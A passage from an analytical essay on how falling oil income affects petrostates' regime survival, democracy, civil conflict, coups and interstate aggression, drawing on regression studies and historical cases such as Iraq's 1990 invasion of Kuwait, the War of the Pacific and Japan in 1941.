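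Large foreign reserves helped delay unrest in Algeria after oil prices fell in 2014. When prices fell in 1986, its reserves covered little more than two months of imports, and nationwide riots broke out two years later. In 2014 they covered about 30 months of imports, the country had almost no foreign debt, and mass protests did not come until 2019. Those protests forced out the president, Abdelaziz Bouteflika, but the army stayed in charge and there was no civil war. Memories of the 1990s civil war may have restrained both the protesters and the army, so the reserves may not fully explain the outcome.

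Control of the army separates the two groups most clearly. Castro, Kim, Saddam and Maduro all found their officers a new source of income after the old one failed, and kept that income within organisations they controlled. Bashir turned to gold, but a rival force collected the income. Gorbachev's army could have held the country together for longer, but he did not want to use it on the necessary scale. This comparison involves some hindsight, because observers tend to conclude that a ruler controlled the army when it did not rebel.

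Emigration helped the governments of Cuba and Venezuela survive. It removed many of the people most likely to protest, and those who left sent money home. It was not essential, since North Korea's government survived with its border mostly closed. Emigration can also weaken a government. In 1989 the flight of East Germans through Hungary encouraged those who stayed to demonstrate. Collapse is also partly why people leave, so it is hard to tell how much their leaving helped prevent it.

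Nearly every poor government that survived had help from abroad. Egypt had American aid, North Korea had Chinese fuel and foreign food, Algeria's generals had European gas customers, and Maduro had loans from China and Russia. Cuba went without a major patron for most of the 1990s and then found one in Chávez, who sent it cheap oil. A worldwide fall in oil demand would leave fewer patrons, because Russia, Venezuela and the Gulf states would lose income at the same time as the governments that needed their help. Poor exporters would depend more on patrons that import oil, such as China and the European Union, but those patrons would have less reason to pay for access to oil.

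## Cross-country statistics on income shocks, regime survival and civil war

Case histories over-represent governments that fell in memorable ways. Regression studies partly avoid this bias by using every country with usable data, including those where low oil prices had no visible political effect. A regression estimates how strongly an outcome such as a coup is associated with oil income, after adjusting for other measured differences between countries. Researchers who use this method disagree about whether losing oil income makes a country more or less democratic, but few find that it starts new civil wars.

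### Why the effect of oil income is hard to isolate

Researchers cannot assign oil income to countries at random, and a country's oil income depends partly on its politics. Andersen and Ross (2014) point out in *The Big Oil Change* that rich democracies invest much more than other countries in extracting their resources, so oil production may be a result of good government as well as an influence on it. War also makes cause and effect hard to separate. Fighting can cut oil income by shutting oil fields. It can also ruin farms and factories, which raises oil's share of the remaining economy. In *Oil, Diamonds, and Civil War* (2006), Ross built measures of oil wealth for 1960–2002 that a country's own conflicts were less likely to have influenced.

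Many researchers use changes in the world oil price instead, because no small exporter controls it. But a price change reaches every exporter in the same year, so its effects are hard to separate from those of other events that year. The Cold War, for instance, ended in the middle of the long oil slump. Researchers usually deal with this by adding a "year effect", which removes the influence of anything that changed everywhere at once. A "country effect" does the same for a country's lasting traits, such as its colonial history. The regression then compares changes in countries that depend heavily on oil with changes in other countries.

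This comparison can understate the damage. Suppose a slump raises the yearly risk of a coup from 3 to 5 percent in heavy oil exporters, and from 3 to 4 percent elsewhere because the exporters stop sending aid to their neighbours. The regression would attribute only the one-point difference to oil, although the slump caused both increases. If a new technology ended demand for oil worldwide, the risk in heavy exporters would rise by the full two percentage points.

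Coups and civil wars are also rare. Twenty exporters, each with a 3 percent yearly risk of a coup, would have 2.4 coups on average in a four-year slump. If the slump raised the risk by half, they would have 3.6. No statistical test could reliably distinguish these two rates in a sample that small, so a finding of "no effect" often means only that there was too little data to detect one.

### Who removes the ruler

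Benjamin Smith's *Oil Wealth and Regime Survival in the Developing World* (2004) covers 107 developing countries from 1960 to 1999. Smith found that regimes with more oil lasted longer and had less protest and fewer civil wars. Neither the boom of the 1970s nor the bust of the 1980s had a significant effect on how long regimes lasted in the most dependent states, although protest increased during the bust. Smith suggested that some rulers had used their early oil income to build parties and state institutions that could carry them through hard times.

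The comparison of 29 exporters during the same slump found that cheap oil had destabilised eleven of them. This need not contradict Smith's result, because the comparison counted riots and failed coups, which a regime can survive. Smith's result is weak evidence about what happens to a regime that loses nearly all its income, since most exporters still earned a good deal of oil money in the late 1980s.

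Hlavac's *Comment on Benjamin Smith (2004)* examines how Smith uses the Polity index, which rates countries from −10 (fully autocratic) to +10 (fully democratic), and how he handles the possibility that conflict damages the economy. The index is a poor guide to regime survival because one dictatorship can replace another without much change in the score. Iran's revolution, for example, replaced a monarchy with an Islamic republic, and both were authoritarian.

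In *Oil and Autocratic Regime Survival*, Wright, Frantz and Geddes (2013) compare each country with itself over time and find that higher oil income lowers the risk that a rival group will overthrow a dictatorship and set up a new one, but does not lower the chance of democratisation. In the published version, they also report that oil income raises military spending in dictatorships, which may deter coups.

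If the same relationship holds when income falls, the main threat to a dictator who loses oil money should come from other would-be dictators. This fits Sudan better than the prediction that rulers without free resources will liberalise. Citizens might gain little when one dictator replaces another, and could suffer during the change. Frantz and Geddes argue in *How oil helps dictatorships survive* that the stability oil provides may spare people the violence and economic destruction that often come with the collapse of an autocratic regime.

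Kevin Morrison's *Oil, Nontax Revenue, and the Redistributional Foundations of Regime Stability* (2009) treats oil income as one form of non-tax revenue, alongside foreign aid and the profits of state companies. Morrison theorizes that this revenue stabilizes democracies by letting them tax the rich less, and dictatorships by letting them spend more on the poor. His regressions, which cover all countries and years with suitable data, support these predictions. If he is right, losing the revenue should threaten democracies because the rich would resist new taxes, and dictatorships because the poor would resist spending cuts.

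The result for democracies is doubtful. *Resource curse in autocracies* (Zakharov 2018) cites evidence that oil prolongs leaders' tenure in autocracies but not in democracies. Most petrostates are authoritarian, so this disagreement affects only a few of them.

### The dispute over oil and democracy

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo questioned the idea of a political "resource curse" in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Earlier studies had mostly compared oil states with other states, which may differ in many ways besides oil. Haber and Menaldo instead followed countries over time, using data that went back as far as 1800. Of the 53 countries they examined that relied on oil or minerals, eight tended to become less democratic as resource income rose, and 19 tended to become more democratic. The other 26 showed no clear pattern. In their main regression, which covers 163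 countries up to 2006, higher oil income was associated with slightly more democracy.

Andersen and Ross reanalysed the same data and made two objections. The first is that comparing Venezuela only with its own past cannot show how it would have developed without oil. Oil states became somewhat more democratic after the mid-1970s, but countries without oil democratised further and faster.

Andersen and Ross's second objection is that oil could not have financed a dictatorship during most of the two centuries Haber and Menaldo study. Before 1918, no country produced as much as $100 worth of oil per head, in 2007 dollars. Only four did in 1949, compared with 49 in 2006. Foreign companies also kept much of the profit until a wave of nationalisations in the 1970s. By one estimate that Andersen and Ross cite, governments' share of oil profits rose from 50 percent in the early 1960s to 98 percent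 in 1974.

Andersen and Ross then allowed the effect of oil to change around 1980. From 1940 to 1980, countries with and without significant oil income became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries below the $100 line became democratic more than twice as often as those above it. With the line at $500, they did so five times as often.

The size of this effect depends heavily on the year the later period begins. In one of their models, an extra $2,618 of oil income per head lowers a country's democracy score over five years by about 1 point out of 100 if the later period begins in 1980, and by 4.7 points if it begins in 1984. Even among authoritarian oil states after 1984, they calculate that oil explains only about 4.5 percent of the variation in democracy over time, so a government that lost its oil income would still have many other reasons to stay authoritarian.

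Missing data also affected the dispute, because many countries lack figures for some years and a standard regression drops those years. Lall used multiple imputation, which fills each gap with several plausible values and accounts for the added uncertainty. His results supported Andersen and Ross, including their finding that the effect appears only after nationalisation. Other researchers ran similar tests and did not find the post-1980 effect robust, so the question remains open.

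The cause of the break is also uncertain. Andersen and Ross think nationalisation gave rulers enough money to resist the wave of democratisation in the 1980s and 1990s, but say they cannot prove this without better data on when each country took control of its oil. *Was the End of the Cold War the Beginning of the Oil Curse?* (Political Violence at a Glance, 2018) raises another possibility in its title. Many dictators without oil lost a superpower patron around 1990, and oil may have mattered more once that support had gone. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, suggest that the curse may exist only in particular periods or places.

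Haber and Menaldo's data cover a long period and give good reason to doubt that natural resources have always harmed democracy. The years since 1980 are more relevant to present-day petrostates, whose governments own most of the oil, but they contain only one great wave of democratisation. Oil may have helped rulers resist that wave, but that does not mean they would democratise if they lost their oil income at a time when few other dictatorships were democratising.

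### What happens when the price changes

Brückner, Ciccone and Tesei, in *Oil Price Shocks, Income, and Democracy*, reached almost the opposite conclusion. They studied oil prices between 1960 and 2007, with 4,782 yearly observations of countries, and measured each country's exposure as follows:

oil price shock = (net oil exports ÷ GDP) × change in the logarithm of the oil price

They then tested whether these shocks predict changes in the Polity score, controlling for country and year effects. Higher prices made exporters slightly more democratic. The most dependent country in their data had net oil exports averaging 18 percent of GDP. If the oil price halves, the log price falls by 0.69, so the shock for that country is 0.18 × −0.69, or about −0.12. Their ten-year estimate of 4.83 implies that the country's Polity score would be about 0.6 points lower ten years later, on a scale that spans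 20 points. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from almost no change to a fall of about 1.2 points.

Brückner and his co-authors found a similar effect when they left out countries that produced or consumed more than 1 percent of the world's oil, whose politics might have influenced the price. They think oil prices affect democracy through national income, which fits the old idea that richer countries become more democratic. They estimate that the same halving of the price would leave income per head about 8 percent lower after ten years.

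Brückner and colleagues assume that oil prices affect democracy only through average income. Rentier theory predicts a second effect in the opposite direction, since expensive oil also gives rulers more money for patronage and police. The researchers tested for a separate effect and found no statistically significant one. One test used changes in the savings rate to isolate income changes that oil prices did not cause, but the savings rate predicted income too weakly for the test to rule out a sizeable direct effect of oil prices.

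In *Resource Windfalls, Political Regimes, and Political Stability* (2016), Francesco Caselli and Andrea Tesei studied how changes in the world price of a country's main export commodity affected democracies and autocracies. A rise in the price had no effect on the political system of democracies. It made autocracies more autocratic, but the effect was almost zero in the most deeply entrenched ones. By this account, falling oil income would do little to open up the harshest dictatorships, but more to open up moderately authoritarian states, which already have some opposition or elections.

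These studies also give some reason to doubt that past price shocks were temporary. Brückner and colleagues could not reject the hypothesis that the oil price follows a random walk, so that today's price is the best forecast of next year's. If it does, a fall in the price should not be expected to reverse. But the price could still rise a lot by chance, so a ruler in a slump can hope for a recovery, which he could not do if buyers no longer needed oil.

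### Countries whose production declined

Depletion is the nearest thing in these statistics to a permanent loss. Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022), in *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, followed 36 countries whose oil and gas output per head peaked between 1960 and 2019 and then declined for at least ten years. Their measure of democracy comes from V-Dem, a project that collects expert ratings. The equation is:

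democracy score = country effect + year effect + β(years since the peak) + error

Each β measures how much more democratic countries were that many years after the peak than in the year before the peak. The table converts the estimates to a 100-point scale. The ranges come from the standard errors.

| Years after the peak | Change in democracy score | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
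| 1 | +1.4 | 0.2 to 2.6 |
| 5 | +5.1 | 0.6 to 9.6 |
| 10 | +7.4 | 1.3 to 13.5 |
| 15 | +8.7 | 2.6 to 14.8 |
| 20 | +9.8 | 3.5 to 16.1 |

The gain after 15 years was about 13 points in the 22 countries that peaked after 1980. It was about 20 points in the six that produced the most oil per head, but six countries are too few to show that large producers differ from small ones. In the 27 countries with revenue data, government revenue fell by around 10 percent of GDP within ten years. Pro-democracy protests became more common and elections more competitive. Violence by government agents did not increase in the first ten years, and it declined after that.

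Some peaks in production did not involve a loss of income. Production per head peaked in the United Arab Emirates, Iran, Qatar, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia between 1972 and 1974, just as soaring oil prices made their governments much richer. Hungary and the United States had some of the largest gains in democracy, but Hungary's owed a great deal to the end of communist rule, and the American government never depended on oil revenue. The average gain remains when Andersen and colleagues remove any single country, and also when they remove 13 countries with a major event near the peak, such as a coup or war.

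The choice of comparison matters here too. Every country in the sample had passed its peak by 2009, so no group of producers remained unaffected throughout. When Andersen and colleagues compare the countries that peaked after 1980 with countries that produce no oil, the oil producers fall steadily behind before the peak, then stop losing ground but do not catch up. This is a more modest change than a gain of 13 points suggests.

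Sarkar and colleagues found no such gains after fast, unplanned losses in six mostly fragile states. Both results could be right if a slow decline gives a government time to bargain with taxpayers. Andersen and colleagues also found no change in democracy before the peak, and they argue that its exact year is hard to predict. A loss caused by AI might be faster than depletion and more widely expected, so lenders and officers could react before revenue fell.

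### Prices and civil war

A fall in commodity prices can increase violence in places that produce one commodity and reduce it in places that produce another, as the economists Oeindrila Dube and Juan Vargas showed in *Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict* (2013). They used yearly data from 978 Colombian municipalities between 1988 and 2005, when left-wing guerrillas, right-wing paramilitaries and the government were fighting. They tested whether a change in the world price of coffee or oil affected violence more in the municipalities that produced that commodity.

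The price of coffee fell by 68 percent between 1997 and 2003. In the average coffee municipality, this led to 18 percent more guerrilla attacks and 31 percent more paramilitary attacks than in places without coffee. Coffee growing employs many people, and their wages and working hours fell, so they gave up less income by joining an armed group. Oil production employs few people but brings local governments a lot of money. When the price of oil rose by 137 percent between 1998 and 2005, paramilitary attacks increased by an additional 14 percent in the average oil municipality, because armed groups had more to steal or extort there.

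Cheap oil should therefore have reduced violence in Colombia's oil districts, but this may not apply to a petrostate. Colombia's government could still collect taxes elsewhere and pay its army. In a state where oil pays most salaries, a lasting fall in oil income would also lower wages, combining the effects of the coffee slump with those of cheaper oil. Comparing municipalities also cannot show what happens when a whole country's army weakens, because that affects all of them.

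In *Economic Shocks and Conflict* (2014), Samuel Bazzi and Christopher Blattman built a price index for each developing country's commodity exports from 1957 to 2007 and looked for effects on conflict at the national level. Changes in the index had no effect on whether new conflicts began, even when the changes were large and the country was already at high risk. There was weak evidence that wars were somewhat shorter and less deadly when prices were higher. Falling prices might therefore prolong wars already under way, perhaps because governments have less to spend on fighting rebels and fighters have fewer other ways to earn a living.

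Graeme Blair, Darin Christensen and Aaron Rudkin pooled 46 natural experiments in *Do Commodity Price Shocks Cause Armed Conflict?* (2021) and also found that the effect depends on the industry. On average, price changes did not affect the likelihood of conflict, but higher prices for labour-intensive farm products reduced it and higher oil prices increased it. If falling prices have the opposite effect, cheaper oil should slightly reduce conflict overall.

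Studies of new oil discoveries are less consistent. Yu-Hsiang Lei and Guy Michaels, in *Do Giant Oilfield Discoveries Fuel Internal Armed Conflicts?* (2014), found that giant discoveries since 1946 raised the incidence of internal conflict by 5 to 8 percentage points, and by more in countries with a recent war or coup. Anca Cotet and Kevin Tsui, in *Oil and Conflict* (2013), found that the link between oil reserves and the onset of civil war disappeared once they controlled for fixed differences between countries. They also used the element of luck in exploration to isolate the effect of discoveries, and found little robust evidence that discoveries lead to violent challenges to the state.

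### Prices and coups

Bazzi and Blattman also found no clear effect of commodity prices on coups, and Cotet and Tsui found no link between oil reserves and attempted coups. These results carry limited weight because coups are rare. Coups might still respond to income shocks more quickly than civil wars do, since officers already have weapons and notice at once when their pay is late.

Frode Martin Nordvik argues that the average combines two opposite effects. *Does Oil Promote or Prevent Coups?* (2019) finds that a rising oil price makes coups more likely in countries with mostly onshore oil and less likely in those with mostly offshore oil. Governments need soldiers to guard onshore fields and pipelines, and a larger army is a greater threat to the government. Rebels can hardly reach offshore platforms, so the government can collect the revenue without expanding the army.

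A falling oil price would then reduce the risk in onshore producers such as Iraq and Algeria and raise it in offshore ones such as Angola. The prediction for onshore producers is questionable, because a government that hired soldiers when oil was expensive still has them when it becomes cheap, and may no longer be able to pay them. Wright and colleagues found that oil income protects dictatorships from rival groups on average, which suggests that losing that income would increase the danger to most of them.

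### From past shocks to a lasting loss of demand

Most of these regressions assume that a fall in income has an equal and opposite effect to a rise of the same size. That is unlikely if, as Sarkar and colleagues argue, the price of loyalty rises faster than it falls. Smith examined booms and busts separately. In studies that combined them, most of the evidence about losing income is inferred from countries that gained it.

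Reserves and loans also soften the effect of a price fall. Andersen and Ross note that most oil-rich countries have a savings fund and that these countries tend to borrow unusually heavily when prices drop. Their estimate of the effect of oil income is almost five times as large when measured over five years instead of one. A lasting loss of income would eventually exhaust the funds and the credit.

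Past shocks were also too small to show what a near-total loss would do. The formula that Brückner and colleagues use cannot describe such a loss, because it uses the logarithm of the price, which falls without limit as the price approaches zero. Politics may change abruptly at some point between a moderate loss and a near-total one. In Zakharov's model, a dictator without institutional limits divides his income between his own security and economic development. As his income falls, he at first cuts development and leaves security alone. Below a certain level he cuts security instead, possibly suddenly. A regression on moderate price falls would mostly reflect the first stage, when the dictator is still safe.

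None of these samples includes a lasting worldwide loss of demand for oil. When one country's oil fields run down, its sales fall, but other exporters still have money to help their allies. According to Clarke, oil-rich states in the Middle East and North Africa used money, weapons or troops to oppose nine of the region's ten major uprisings in 2011 and 2019. A week after Egypt's 2013 coup, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Kuwait announced $12 billion in aid for the new government. Egypt counts as a country with little oil in a regression, so none of that government's survival is attributed to oil income.

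## Evidence on whether exporters that lose income attack other states

Oil money pays for wars abroad as well as patronage at home, so an exporter that loses it might fight less. It might instead lash out, which means starting or escalating a conflict abroad because it is losing income or its leaders are losing power at home. Statistical studies disagree about which response is more common, and the wars that look most like lashing out also had other causes.

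### Oil income and revolutionary governments

Colgan (2010), in *Oil and Revolutionary Governments*, counted militarised interstate disputes among 170 countries from 1945 to 2001. In these disputes, which range from minor incidents to full-scale wars, one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. Petrostates, defined by the common cut-off of net oil export revenue of at least 10 percent of GDP, started disputes at almost twice the rate of other states. They were on the defending side only 30 percent more often, so their higher rate of disputes is due more to their own aggression than to outsiders trying to seize their oil.

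A small group of revolutionary governments accounted for nearly all of this aggression. Colgan called a government revolutionary if its leader had come to power through armed force or a mass uprising and then transformed the country in at least three of seven areas, such as property ownership or the relationship between religion and the state. His examples include Iran after 1979, Iraq under Saddam Hussein and Libya under Muammar Qaddafi. The table gives his estimates of how many disputes a typical country starts each year, with population, income, democracy and number of neighbours held at their averages.

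| Government | Other states | Petrostates |
|---|---|---|
| Not revolutionary | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Revolutionary | 0.16 | 0.39 |

Colgan argues that oil gives rulers more freedom to fight but also more reason not to. A ruler with oil money can buy off critics, so he risks less at home if a war goes badly. Saddam kept power after two disastrous wars, and Colgan knew of no petrostate leader who had lost office because of foreign adventurism. But war can also interrupt exports and lead other governments to freeze the exporter's assets abroad. Revolutionary leaders have already taken great risks to gain power, so they are more likely to fight despite these dangers.

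If the rates in the table applied to states that lost their oil, a revolutionary petrostate would start 0.16 disputes a year instead of 0.39, while other petrostates would hardly change. A revolution could change the rate more than losing oil would. If revolutionaries overthrew a conservative monarchy that still had substantial exports, its rate could rise from 0.09 to 0.39. These predictions are shaky because most of the countries without oil in the data never had much of it, whereas a former petrostate would still own the weapons it bought during the boom.

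The result holds when Colgan removes important countries one at a time and when he compares each country only with itself. But it is based on 125 yearly observations of revolutionary petrostates, many of them in the Middle East. He found no similar effect for other minerals, but only seven observations combined a revolutionary government with large mineral income, which is too few to say how a state that depends on copper or gold would behave.

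Foreign alliances may also explain part of the difference. Hagerdal (2021) points out that Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are deeply autocratic but have started few disputes and have been close allies of the United States. Three exporters that have been more aggressive are among the most frequent targets of American military intervention. A monarchy that relies on American protection has good reason to avoid starting disputes, and it might behave differently if that protection ended along with the world's need for its oil.

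### Expensive oil and cheap oil

Colgan mainly compares kinds of government, so his work shows little about what happens when the oil price changes. Hendrix examined this in *Oil Prices and Interstate Conflict Behavior* (2014), which covers 153 countries between 1947 and 2001. When the price rose by one standard deviation, from its average of $33.81 a barrel to about $52, exporters had 13 percent more disputes, according to The American Interest's *Do High Oil Prices Mean More International Conflict* (2018). Other countries had no such increase. In a summary for Good Authority, Hendrix wrote that exporters' risk of a dispute is about 30 percent higher when oil is $67 a barrel than when it is $24.

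Hendrix also found that exporters were significantly more prone to disputes than other countries when oil was above $77 a barrel. Below $33 they appeared less prone to them, but this difference could easily be due to chance. The published version, *Oil Prices and Interstate Conflict* (Hendrix 2015), found that the extra disputes arise because petrostates start them rather than because they become more attractive targets.

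The $77 threshold deserves little weight. It is more than two standard deviations above the average price in the data, so it probably depends heavily on a few years around 1980, the period of the Iranian revolution and Iraq's invasion of Iran. Those events helped raise oil prices. Hendrix checked whether disputes raise the price and found no such effect over whole years, but this test covers disputes in general, most of which are far smaller than the Iran–Iraq War.

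Blankenship, Hasan and colleagues (2024) reached the opposite conclusion in a newer study. They found that a petrostate starts about 0.025 disputes a year when the oil price is one standard deviation below its average, and 0.012 when it is one standard deviation above. For 25 petrostates, that is about one dispute every year and a half when oil is cheap and one every three years or so when it is expensive. They also found more disputes after prices had been falling for three or five years. When oil was cheap, petrostates were more likely to target other petrostates, as one would expect if exporters were fighting over a shrinking market.

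It is unclear why the two studies disagree. Hendrix's data stop in 2001, but Blankenship and colleagues' result changed little when they ended their analysis in 2004 and controlled for revolutionary governments. The effect they found is weaker in some versions that compare each country with its own past. Because disputes are rare, a few aggressive governments could influence either result. The price of oil alone is therefore a poor guide to whether an exporter will fight.

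In a later discussion with Hendrix, Colgan accepted that cheap oil might sometimes make exporters more aggressive. A ruler might seek success abroad to make up for a weak economy, and would still have the weapons bought when oil was expensive. Colgan's examples were Russia's intervention in Syria and Saudi Arabia's war in Yemen. But Russia also used force when oil was expensive. Oil cost over $100 a barrel when Russia invaded Georgia in 2008 and seized Crimea in 2014, compared with about $50 when it sent forces to Syria in 2015, according to The American Interest. Russian military spending had doubled between 2003 and 2013, so the Syrian campaign used forces that expensive oil had helped to build.

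According to Colgan's theory, rulers avoid war partly to protect future oil sales. Once they believe that a permanent loss of demand will end those sales, this reason for peace becomes much weaker, while their aircraft and missiles may remain usable for another ten or twenty years. The danger might therefore be greatest after rulers come to expect the loss and before they run short of spare parts and soldiers' pay, though no study has tested this.

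### Iraq's invasion of Kuwait

The most familiar example of an exporter attacking another state after losing income is Iraq, which invaded Kuwait in 1990. Iraq owed about $80 billion after its eight-year war with Iran. Its oil revenue in 1989 was $13.3 billion, half its prewar level, according to *The Origins of the Iraqi Invasion of Kuwait Reconsidered* (Chardell 2023). Even a somewhat higher oil price and a larger OPEC quota would have added only about $1 billion a year by 1992.

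Kuwait was meanwhile pumping more oil than its quota allowed, because it wanted a low price to encourage oil use and discourage the search for substitutes. In January 1990 Iraq asked Kuwait to forgive a debt of $8 billion and give it another $10 billion, and the Kuwaiti ruler refused. The next month, Saddam reportedly told other Arab leaders that he needed $30 billion and would know how to take it if the Gulf states did not pay.

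In July, Kuwait promised to respect its quota, but within days its oil minister said it would pump as much as it liked from October. Iraq also accused Kuwait of stealing $2.4 billion worth of oil from a field on their shared border. Iraqi planners had considered taking only two islands and a strip of land, but in late July Saddam decided to seize the whole country, and his army invaded on 2 August.

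The political scientist Emily Meierding argues in "Petro-Myths and Petro-Realities", the conclusion of *The Oil Wars Myth* (2020), that states almost never go to war to grab oil. She counts Iraq's 1990 invasion of Kuwait as the only "oil gambit" in about a century, meaning an attack on another country's oil by a state that believes its survival is at stake. She argues that such an attack also requires a weak neighbour with oil and a government that has tried every other way of raising money. She thinks Saddam Hussein believed the United States was determined to overthrow him, and that the American military presence in the Gulf strengthened this belief.

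Chardell puts even more weight on fear. Saddam expected the decline of the Soviet Union to leave the United States without a rival for about five years, and he thought the United States and Israel would use that time to destroy his government. He came to see Kuwait's overproduction as part of the plot. Several foreign observers, including Israeli military intelligence, concluded that his fear was genuine.

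This evidence undermines the idea that Saddam wanted only money, but fear and debt could easily have reinforced each other. An indebted Iraq could take Kuwait's overproduction for an attack when a richer Iraq might have ignored it. Saddam would probably not have invaded Kuwait that summer if his income had been intact, since most of his complaints were about money. But he had attacked Iran in 1980, when Iraq's oil income was close to a record, so the lost revenue explains his choice of target and the timing better than it explains his willingness to go to war.

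Saddam could also blame his losses on a weak neighbour and hope to stop them by force, an option that an exporter losing customers to a new technology would not have. Yet a permanent fall in demand could lead to a quarrel like the one between Iraq and Kuwait. If low-cost producers expected their oil to become unsellable, they would have reason to pump as much as possible now, which would lower the price for neighbours with higher costs or larger debts. A conflict between them would fit the finding that petrostates tend to target one another when oil is cheap.

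### Guano and the War of the Pacific

Peru's loss of guano income in the nineteenth century is closer to a permanent loss. Guano, the dried droppings of seabirds, was sold as fertiliser and at its height supplied roughly three quarters of the Peruvian government's revenue. The government borrowed heavily in London against future sales, largely to build railways. By the 1870s the best deposits were running out and buyers were switching to nitrate. Peru stopped paying its foreign debts in 1876.

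Peru responded by trying to take control of the substitute, nitrate. Much of the world's supply came from its southern province of Tarapacá, where Peruvian, Chilean and European companies owned the nitrate works. An 1875 law allowed the government to buy them out. It paid with certificates that it promised to redeem with a foreign loan, but it could not raise the loan. Chilean investors were among those who lost money.

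The war began over a tax in neighbouring Bolivia, which then had a coastline with its own nitrate. In an 1874 treaty, Bolivia had promised not to raise taxes on Chilean businesses there for 25 years. In 1878 its government, short of money after a drought, imposed a tax of ten centavos on each quintal (about 46 kilograms) of nitrate that a Chilean company exported. When it refused to pay, Bolivia prepared to auction the company's property on 14 February 1879. Chilean troops occupied the port of Antofagasta that day. Peru had a secret defensive alliance with Bolivia, and in April Chile declared war on both.

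Peru and Bolivia were short of money, but neither attacked a neighbour. They tried to raise revenue at the expense of foreign investors, and Chile, the investors' home country, used force. Chile was also in a slump, with low copper and wheat prices, but it did not depend on a single source of income. The prospect of nitrate revenue may have made war more attractive to Chilean politicians, although the broken treaty gave them a separate reason to act.

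Peru would have had less need to take over the nitrate works if it had kept its guano income. It might still have wanted to control a product that competed with guano, and Bolivia might have imposed its tax anyway. The lost income probably did more to make Peru vulnerable than to cause the war, because Peru could not afford to match two armoured warships that Chile had bought in Britain. A modern petrostate might similarly seize foreign-owned mines, ports or data centres to replace its oil revenue, and then have to defend them with an army it could no longer maintain.

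### Japan in 1941

Japan bought about four fifths of its oil from the United States. In July 1941 Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, and the American government froze Japan's assets, which in practice stopped the oil sales. Britain and the Dutch East Indies imposed similar restrictions. Japan had perhaps two years' worth of oil in storage, or less in a major war. Its leaders also knew that a large American shipbuilding programme would soon make the US Navy far stronger than theirs. In December they attacked Pearl Harbor and began to invade South-East Asia, where their main objective was the oil of the Dutch East Indies.

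In Powell's theory of preventive war, a declining state becomes less likely to win the longer it waits. Japan was in a similar position, but as an importer that had lost a supply, it could hope to replace American oil by capturing wells elsewhere. An exporter that has lost its customers cannot get them back by conquest.

The political scientist Rosemary Kelanic, whose work H-Diplo's *Roundtable 13-4* discusses, identifies three ways great powers protect themselves against an oil cutoff: self-sufficiency, indirect control of foreign supplies and direct control. Japan had tried to make fuel from coal, with little success, and its negotiations with the Dutch had failed to secure enough oil. That left direct control, unless Japan gave up its conquests. A declining exporter with a large fund or taxable industries would have more choices than Japan had.

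Japan might have attacked later, or not at all, if oil had kept arriving. But it had been fighting in China since 1937, and its expansion was the reason for the embargo, so Meierding counts its seizure of oil as part of a war it had already started for other reasons. Japan was also beginning to lose an export to technology, since nylon stockings went on sale across the United States in 1940 and threatened its silk trade. Falling silk sales did not set a deadline for war as its shrinking oil reserves did.

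### Ways to fight without invading

Meierding argues in *The Oil Price Crash and International Petro-Politics* (2020) that an exporter short of money might choose something cheaper than an invasion. She expects falling income to tempt some rulers into quarrels with their neighbours but also to limit how far they can take them. After oil prices fell in 2014, Maduro's government in Venezuela revived a claim to a large part of Guyana, where ExxonMobil had just found oil. In her book, Meierding counts fewer than twenty minor armed clashes over oil in about a century and finds that they consistently failed to escalate.

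Threatening shipping can cause a lot of damage for little money. In late 2023 the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen with Iranian support, began attacking ships in the Red Sea with drones and missiles, and many companies sent their ships around Africa instead. Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz in 2026 affected much more oil. Such threats work because other countries need the cargo. An exporter that expects oil to become less important may therefore use this leverage early, but this is a poor long-term strategy because it would give customers another reason to replace oil.

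Exporters can also pay armed groups to fight for them. A militia costs much less than an army, and its sponsor can deny responsibility, but its fighters expect regular pay. When American sanctions reduced Iran's oil income in 2018 and 2019, Hezbollah, the Lebanese group that Iran supports, reportedly cut salaries. Losing income should therefore weaken this form of aggression fairly quickly, unless the groups raise their own money through smuggling or local taxes.

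A state that loses income can raise money by selling weapons. North Korea, which lost its Soviet support around 1990, sold missiles to Iran, Pakistan and Syria over the next decade. It also helped Syria build a nuclear reactor, which Israel bombed in 2007. More recently it has supplied Russia with shells and soldiers. American investigators blame its hackers for stealing about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from a single exchange in 2025. A petrostate with advanced weapons or skilled hackers could raise money in similar ways, and its need for money would make it less selective about customers.

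### Russia

Russia has the world's largest nuclear arsenal, and oil and gas have supplied between roughly a quarter and a half of its federal revenue over the past decade. It can do nearly everything smaller exporters can, on a larger scale. It has cut gas supplies to Europe and sent mercenaries to African governments that pay partly with mining rights. European officials also blame it for arson and for parcels that caught fire in the freight network. These operations cost little compared with the war in Ukraine, so a fall in oil income would not force Russia to stop them.

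In *Oil, climate and war* (2024), the historian Alexander Etkind argues that Russia has already fought a preventive war against the loss of oil demand. The European Union adopted plans to halve its emissions by 2030 and reach net zero by 2050, which threatened Russia's main export market, and Russia invaded Ukraine soon afterwards. Etkind adds that exporters have a strong motive to control the countries their pipelines cross, because those countries could block the trade. He accepts that Russia also had imperial ambitions.

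Etkind's main evidence is the timing, but other facts count against his explanation. Oil cost nearly $100 a barrel when the full-scale invasion began in February 2022, and Russia's export income was high. The attack led Europe to give up most Russian gas far sooner than its climate plans required. Russian leaders may have expected a quick victory and a weak European response, so the loss of gas sales does not rule out Etkind's explanation. But he would need evidence that the people who chose the war were thinking about future oil demand.

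The Soviet Union is the only nuclear-armed petrostate to have collapsed after losing a large part of its income, and it became less aggressive as its money ran out. It withdrew from Afghanistan in 1989 and gave up Eastern Europe. That restraint depended on Gorbachev's choices and on the need for Western loans. A government already under heavy sanctions would have fewer loans to lose by attacking another state.

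Poverty also made Russia rely more on nuclear weapons. In 1993, with its conventional army in poor condition, Russia dropped the Soviet pledge never to use nuclear weapons first. Nuclear missiles cost less to keep than a modern army large enough to defend the country, so a poorer Russia might threaten to use them in smaller crises. It might also lose control of some of them. After 1991, the United States paid to secure and dismantle weapons in former Soviet republics, whose governments could not reliably pay the guards and scientists. Such a programme requires trust that the American and Russian governments no longer have in each other.

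### Attacking the source of the decline

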